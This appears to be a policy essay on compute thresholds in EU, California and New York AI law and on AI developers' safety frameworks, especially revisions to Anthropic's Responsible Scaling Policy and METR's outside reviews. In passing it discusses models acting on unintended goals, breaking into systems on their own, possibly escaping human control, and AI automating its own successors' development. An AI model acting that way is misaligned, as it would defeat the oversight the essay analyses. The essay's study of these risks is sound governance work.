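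The second model would be hardly any more dangerous than the first, but every threshold has cases like this. Compute is still a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because the developer knows the figure early, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the act's preamble, which explains that a company has to allocate computing power before a large training run and so can tell in advance that it will cross the line. By contrast, the capital ratios that bank regulators used often fell only after much of the damage was done.

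Compute is harder to measure than the formula suggests. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that there is no standard method for measuring it. The European Commission published guidelines that year on how it would apply the threshold, but according to its *General FAQ*, they are not legally binding.

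### Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

President Biden set the first of these thresholds in an executive order in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a small model that can design viruses may be more dangerous than a large one that writes text. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the threshold had become outdated.

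California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act kept the 10²⁶ threshold but not the lower one for models trained on biological data. The table compares both laws with the EU's AI Act on the six parts of a binding rule.

| Part | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Training compute | Training compute and the developer's revenue | Training compute and the developer's revenue |
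| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million a year for most duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million a year |
| Consequence | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours |
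| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Way out | The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | No procedure for contesting coverage | No procedure for contesting coverage |
| Way to amend | The Commission adopts a delegated act | The legislature passes a new law | The legislature passes a new law |

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The maximum fines in both states are small for a company that can afford such a training run: $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

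A start-up that crossed California's AI threshold would have to publish some basic information and report critical incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million. Even a large company mostly decides for itself what its framework requires.

The EU's threshold differs in that both the developer and the Commission can challenge the result. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most powerful models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII* begin with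 the number of parameters, the training data and the compute, and the act also lists test results, autonomy and the number of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

The designation power is the EU's main protection against a dangerous model trained with little compute, but the Commission seems to have made little use of it so far. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts and new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but does not mention designating any model. In February the Commission had listed its work on the criteria for systemic risk among its lower priorities, according to an internal note summarized in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

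The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, it can have a model withdrawn from the market.

The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that the AI Office relies mainly on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and will use formal powers where these are not enough. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Starting with informal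 talks makes sense for a small team, but outsiders can't easily judge how well the talks work. Critics of informal bank supervision had the same complaint.

### More than 30 models, and rising

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ in mid-2025. It found another 22 that were probably below the line but might not be.

The count is uncertain because many developers don't publish enough information to calculate their models' training compute. Epoch AI rated only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision and 10 as speculative. For some models, it estimated compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which wrongly put it above the EU line, when the true figure was 7.9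 × 10²⁴. The Commission can demand the actual figure, but the public usually has to rely on estimates like these.

Not all 33 models have to meet the duties yet. Companies whose models were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance, and developers have already retired some of the older ones.

The number of models above the threshold will keep growing, though. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If the evaluation unit still had 36 people, that would be about three to eight models per person.

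The American thresholds are aging in the same way. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, when New York's law takes effect, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave about 10 and its aggressive scenario about 80. Smaller developers will be exempt from most of the duties under the revenue test, so the workload in California and New York should grow more slowly than the number of models.

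### Should the EU raise its line?

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. It also listed Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who often warns of the technology's dangers, among the experts who supported a revision. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that independent experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice for AI developers also requested an increase, along with many more staff for the AI Office. The submission in the German lobby register called for a threshold of 10²⁶, ideally before the duties began.

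Experts who worry about AI risk and companies that want fewer obligations both support a higher threshold, so it is hard to call raising it regulatory capture. The experts may want a small office to concentrate on the most dangerous models, while the companies may want to be exempt.

Epoch AI gave numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33 models it listed, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The other 23 included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and two models from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵.

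The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can do this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025, and it made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that in April it still had not committed to a change, although dozens more models were expected to cross the threshold within months. The threshold in force at the end of July was still 10²⁵.

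A duty to act "when necessary" lets the official decide what is necessary. The US Department of Energy had a similar duty to review the nuclear waste fee and left the fee unchanged for three decades.

The Commission has some reason to hesitate to raise the threshold. Setting it too low creates some unnecessary work for developers of harmless models, but setting it too high may let a dangerous model escape scrutiny. A single increase also wouldn't solve the problem for long. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then be as far behind the largest models as 10²⁵ is now.

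The EU could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run and cover, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. In the same scenario, this would cover only about 11 notable models released in 2030. The workload would stay steady, but coverage would depend on how a model's compute compares with the largest run rather than on how dangerous the model is. A model that can help someone build a weapon could fall below the threshold when a competitor trains a much larger one. The threshold would also depend on a compute figure that leading developers often keep secret.

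### A deadline that moved six days before it arrived

The EU did delay another part of the AI Act in 2026. Companies that make "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing credit, were due to meet detailed requirements from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, gave them until December 2, 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is August 2, 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

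The main practical problem was that companies lacked technical standards telling them how to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

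Without standards, companies would have had to guess what many of the requirements meant, so a delay was defensible. The Commission first proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates above. Parliament and the governments instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but don't guarantee that the standards will be ready in time.

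The delay may lead companies to take the next deadline less seriously, because those that spent money to be ready by August 2026 did worse than those that bet on an extension. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act overregulates, also criticized the amendment. She wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time.

Besides its delays, the amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The package took about eight months to go from proposal to law. Changing the compute threshold requires only a delegated act, yet the Commission had been discussing an update for at least a year. The amendment may have moved faster because thousands of companies faced an August deadline,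 while nothing forced a decision on the threshold.

### What the threshold leaves out

Compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. When the EU set its compute threshold, developers improved their models mostly by pretraining bigger ones on more text. Since late 2024, they have gained a lot from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at problems, and from letting models reason longer before answering.

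SB 53 explicitly counts computation used for reinforcement learning, and the AI Act's preamble counts any computation meant to improve a model's abilities before release. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the EU threshold. But neither law counts the computation a model uses while serving customers. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 100 times as much computation as one that writes 1,000, and it can solve much harder problems, but its legal status is the same.

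Better methods also let developers build more capable models with the same compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold. A month later, the company released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. R1 was one of the strongest models of early 2025, yet it would have fallen below the threshold, while the original GPT-4, which was much weaker by then, would have been above it.

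A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named distillation, greater efficiency and reinforcement learning as problems for the EU's threshold. New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation in the version of the RAISE Act it passed that June, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

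The lobbying submission also warned that a developer just below the line might avoid small safety improvements because the extra training would push its model over, much as the French firms stopped at 49 employees. This could happen, but only with models very close to the line, and the largest developers show no sign of limiting their training to stay under it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3's training compute was 46 times the EU's threshold.

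### A filter for closer scrutiny

These errors matter less if crossing the threshold leads only to a closer look, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024. Their paper *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve attention, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Suppose a regulator faces 2,000 new models a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing every model would cost $2 billion. A compute threshold that selects 60 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones, would cut the cost to $60 million but miss two dangerous models. A lower threshold that catches all 20 might select 300 models and cost $300 million. The extra $240 million is worth spending if testing would prevent more than $120 million of expected harm from each of the two missed models. SB 53 addresses disasters that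 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If each missed model had more than a 12 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage that testing would prevent, that would justify the lower threshold.

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that dangerous models tend to be large, which critics doubt. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for thresholds to work as governments were using them. If many dangerous models are small and specialized, even a much lower threshold would miss them, and regulators would do better to look at what each model is for.

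California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in September 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. He wrote that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a crude proxy is easier to accept in SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report information, than in SB 1047, which would have exposed them to lawsuits over unsafe models.

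### Other things a law could measure

A law could apply to models that can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, however much compute was used to train them. In Halac and Yared's terms, a compute threshold is an instrument-based rule, because the developer controls compute directly, and a capability threshold is closer to a target-based rule. A target-based rule is better only for someone who can predict results well. AI developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting particular abilities.

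A capability threshold also depends on tests run after most of the training, and a developer that tests half-heartedly will find fewer dangers. The lobbying submission called capability tests the best measure but proposed them only as an optional alternative for now, because they go out of date quickly and lack common standards. If developers could choose, each would presumably pick whichever measure exempted its model.

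The AI Act can combine the two kinds of rule. A compute threshold can determine which models are tested, and the Commission can use the results to exempt harmless models above the threshold and designate dangerous ones below it. But this requires a regulator with enough skilled people to run or check the tests, which the Commission doesn't yet seem to have.

Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested using a company's spending on AI research and development as the trigger. This would cover everything a company does, including models it uses only internally, whether new abilities came from pretraining or something else. But it would miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model. California and New York have partly adopted the idea with their revenue test, but revenue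 seems a worse measure than spending, since an AI company can raise billions of dollars without selling a product, as Safe Superintelligence did.

A law could also base its threshold on what a developer spends to train a model. The first version of New York's bill combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with one of $100 million in computing costs. As chips improve, the same spending threshold allows more compute. If the price of computation falls by 30 percent a year, $100 million buys almost three times as much after three years. This keeps the law focused on expensive models, but models with a dangerous ability can fall outside it once they become cheap to train.

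The EU's requirements for developers match Schuett and colleagues' advice to start with broad principles. The act tells developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and leaves most of the detail to the code of practice. Following the code doesn't give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following official standards would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models. However, lawmakers started with an exact number when deciding who is covered, because they had one that was easy to measure.

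California's law at least requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must recommend changes to the legislature, but legislators can ignore the advice.

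## What happened to AI companies' own commitments?

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, committed to pause development if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. No law had required the commitment, so nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

The commitment was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on these frameworks when writing their own requirements.

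### How an if-then promise works

A framework of the original kind has three parts. The company names a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. It lists the safeguards it will need by then, such as filters for dangerous requests and better protection against model theft. It also promises not to proceed if those safeguards aren't ready.

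This approach targets danger more directly than the compute thresholds in AI law, but someone has to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to require safeguards. Under a voluntary framework, the company that would pay for those safeguards makes that decision.

Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion, and getting caught ignoring a threshold would cost it $20 billion in lost trust and business. If everyone can see that its model has crossed the threshold, the company will pause. But if the test results are so unclear that it has only a 10 percent chance of getting caught, continuing costs $2 billion on average, and the company has a good reason to decide that its model is still below the threshold. It would still install safeguards that cost $1 billion, because that is less than the $2 billion it would expect to lose. So a promise enforced only by reputation can produce useful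 safeguards without producing a pause.

### From 2023 to the safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what much stronger models would require.

The first version had a narrow escape clause, which Williams and Freund quote as applying in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic would also have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. An ordinary competitor with weaker protections could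 therefore trigger the clause, and by 2024 it was easy to imagine one doing so.

That October Anthropic also admitted it had not fully followed the first version. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It considered the added risk minimal. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

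Anthropic made two more changes to its policy shortly before the policy's first big test. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

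Anthropic wasn't sure the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them, and some other companies have since built similar ones. This is the best evidence that an if-then promise can change what a company does.

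### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, doesn't contain this language and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

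Anthropic committed to maintaining its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its reasons for continuing. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as public but not binding. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop most foreign governments from stealing a model, are now only recommendations for the industry.

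Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, includes some commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's own researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, Anthropic will delay such a model until it has a strong case that the model is safe. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay its own if necessary to match their safety measures. The second commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless or secretive.

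Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of biological weapons. Since July it has had to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report. But it may now share the complete report with as few as 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance.

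The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic now sets it at a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to 81 times as much. In July the company added that a model wouldn't cross the threshold if AI tools sped up research a lot but other sources of progress slowed enough to cancel the gain, reasoning that steady progress was less likely to turn into runaway acceleration. This may be right, but it means that AI could be doing most of the work of building its successors while the company remains below the threshold.

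The nonbinding goals have had some effect. Anthropic planned to build an internal system to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. The company finished the system in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models already exist by the time such studies end.

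Anthropic's second reason was that competitors had made no equivalent promise. If it paused alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Some safeguards would also be too difficult for any single company to implement alone. The research organization RAND described a security standard, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND called it "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be helping by now, but the political climate turned against regulation.

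Fourth, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that the prospect of very expensive safeguards or a pause gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk. The $5 billion example has the same problem.

The argument about impossible safeguards is the strongest, since nobody benefits from a promise that a company can't keep. The argument about competitors is weaker as a reason to change the policy in 2026, because Anthropic had already written an escape clause for that problem and acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

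### The critics and GovAI

Some people who had taken the pause commitment as binding complained that Anthropic had made it look firmer than it was. They have a point, because the policy described itself as a public commitment in its first sentence and put the escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct the impression. A safety researcher who took a job there partly because of the promise can't easily undo that decision, nor can a politician who judged a law less urgent because of it.

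Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first. They worried that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

They became more positive after studying the details. They thought Anthropic's best option was to drop the promise openly, rather than keep it and fall behind or keep it and use the escape clause. They valued the Risk Reports, particularly because these also cover some models the company uses internally. But they thought the company could have made more unconditional commitments with little downside, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

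They make a good argument for honesty, but they compare only the options left in 2026. Anthropic could have described its promise as conditional from the start, and then it would have had less trust to lose.

### Broken promise or honest learning?

One explanation is time inconsistency. A promise to pause brought benefits right away, because it attracted cautious employees and encouraged other companies to adopt frameworks. The drawbacks would come only when a model reached a high threshold, and by then keeping the promise would seem like a bad idea even to managers who had made it sincerely.

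The other explanation is that Anthropic learned something. Nobody in 2023 had much experience testing models for dangerous abilities, so the first set of thresholds was unlikely to be right.

The timing of the change fits time inconsistency. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. However, a company also learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, so the timing would be much the same if Anthropic had made the change because of what it had learned.

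The direction of the changes is a bit more informative. Suppose half of honest revisions loosen a policy, while nine in ten revisions by a company avoiding costs do. If five of six revisions loosened the policy, the odds that the company was avoiding costs would rise almost fourfold. Anthropic's record is hard to score this way because one version can loosen some parts and tighten others. It has mostly loosened its most expensive promises, and its additions mainly concern transparency and oversight. A first draft that was too strict would produce a similar pattern.

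Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections even though they cost money every day. This gives some support to the learning explanation, because a company that abandoned every promise when it became expensive would have weakened those protections too.

Anthropic's internal records would be better evidence. If its forecasts from 2023 already assumed that competitors wouldn't pause and that the highest levels of security weren't achievable, the company has since learned little that could justify the change. A law that bound every developer would also be a good test. If Anthropic opposed a mandatory pause even though its competitors would have to pause too, its argument about them would look like an excuse.

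Anthropic has so far asked for binding legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the legislative principles that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November, which include outside audits and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company that expected to be tempted to break its commitments should want such rules, although a leading company can also gain from rules that burden smaller competitors more.

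On November 30, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Hacking isn't one of the policy's four thresholds, though a model that breaks into systems on its own could fall under the threshold for misalignment, which means acting on goals the developer didn't intend. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic can show restraint without a binding promise, but it's weak evidence about whether the company would accept a large loss, because its shares rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

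### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind may do if competitors are careless

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also lets the company relax its safeguards because of a competitor, but only if it confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

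The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a much vaguer clause. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It didn't say how careless a competitor would have to be before it relaxed a safeguard, or promise to tell anyone first.

OpenAI's clause is better because outsiders would at least know if the company had used it. But OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than its most careless competitor's, and it judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased.

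### METR's reviews

Anthropic is relying less on fixed thresholds and more on outside reviewers. The most important reviewer so far is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's first Risk Report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR 2026).

In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic's policy commits it unconditionally to maintaining this kind of protection, so someone needs to check that the company is keeping even its unconditional promises.

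METR reviewed the misalignment part of the second report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is not very reassuring, because a safety argument based on a model's limitations gets weaker as models become more capable.

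Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. That month it also began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without the company's permission.

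Anthropic can still control which evidence METR publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, but the removal leaves readers relying on METR's judgment.

The assessment dealt with the threshold that Anthropic had found hard to define. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice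 as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

The uncertainty is too great to say for sure whether the company is above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

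Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry to be an effective check, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and even they left 31 findings unresolved at Silicon Valley Bank. METR can only publish its criticism. That is still useful, because it pointed out weaknesses in Anthropic's case in both May and October.

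### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the accord had no dates at first, and that the companies agreed on the following deadlines in December:

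- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't set a date for the auditor to finish. Without a firm deadline, a company can put off a safety review for a long time, as the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant did. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so the standards could differ a lot between companies.

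*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it's too early to focus on auditing because AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute. Accountants have agreed rules for checking a bank's books, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop such standards.

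| | Who writes the requirements | Who checks | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Its executives, with the board's approval | Its own staff, plus a yearly outside review of its procedures | Its executives and board |
| METR's reviews | METR decides what counts as good evidence | METR, using evidence that Anthropic provides | Nobody, though METR can publish criticism |
| White House accord | The companies and the White House agree on the commitments, and each company writes its own standards | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board | Nobody has a legal power to |

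Under state law, California's attorney general can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published safety framework. But Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily break the law.

The White House could still pressure a company that ignored the accord, since the federal government buys AI services and decides which chips Nvidia may export. The officials in charge at the time would decide whether to do so.
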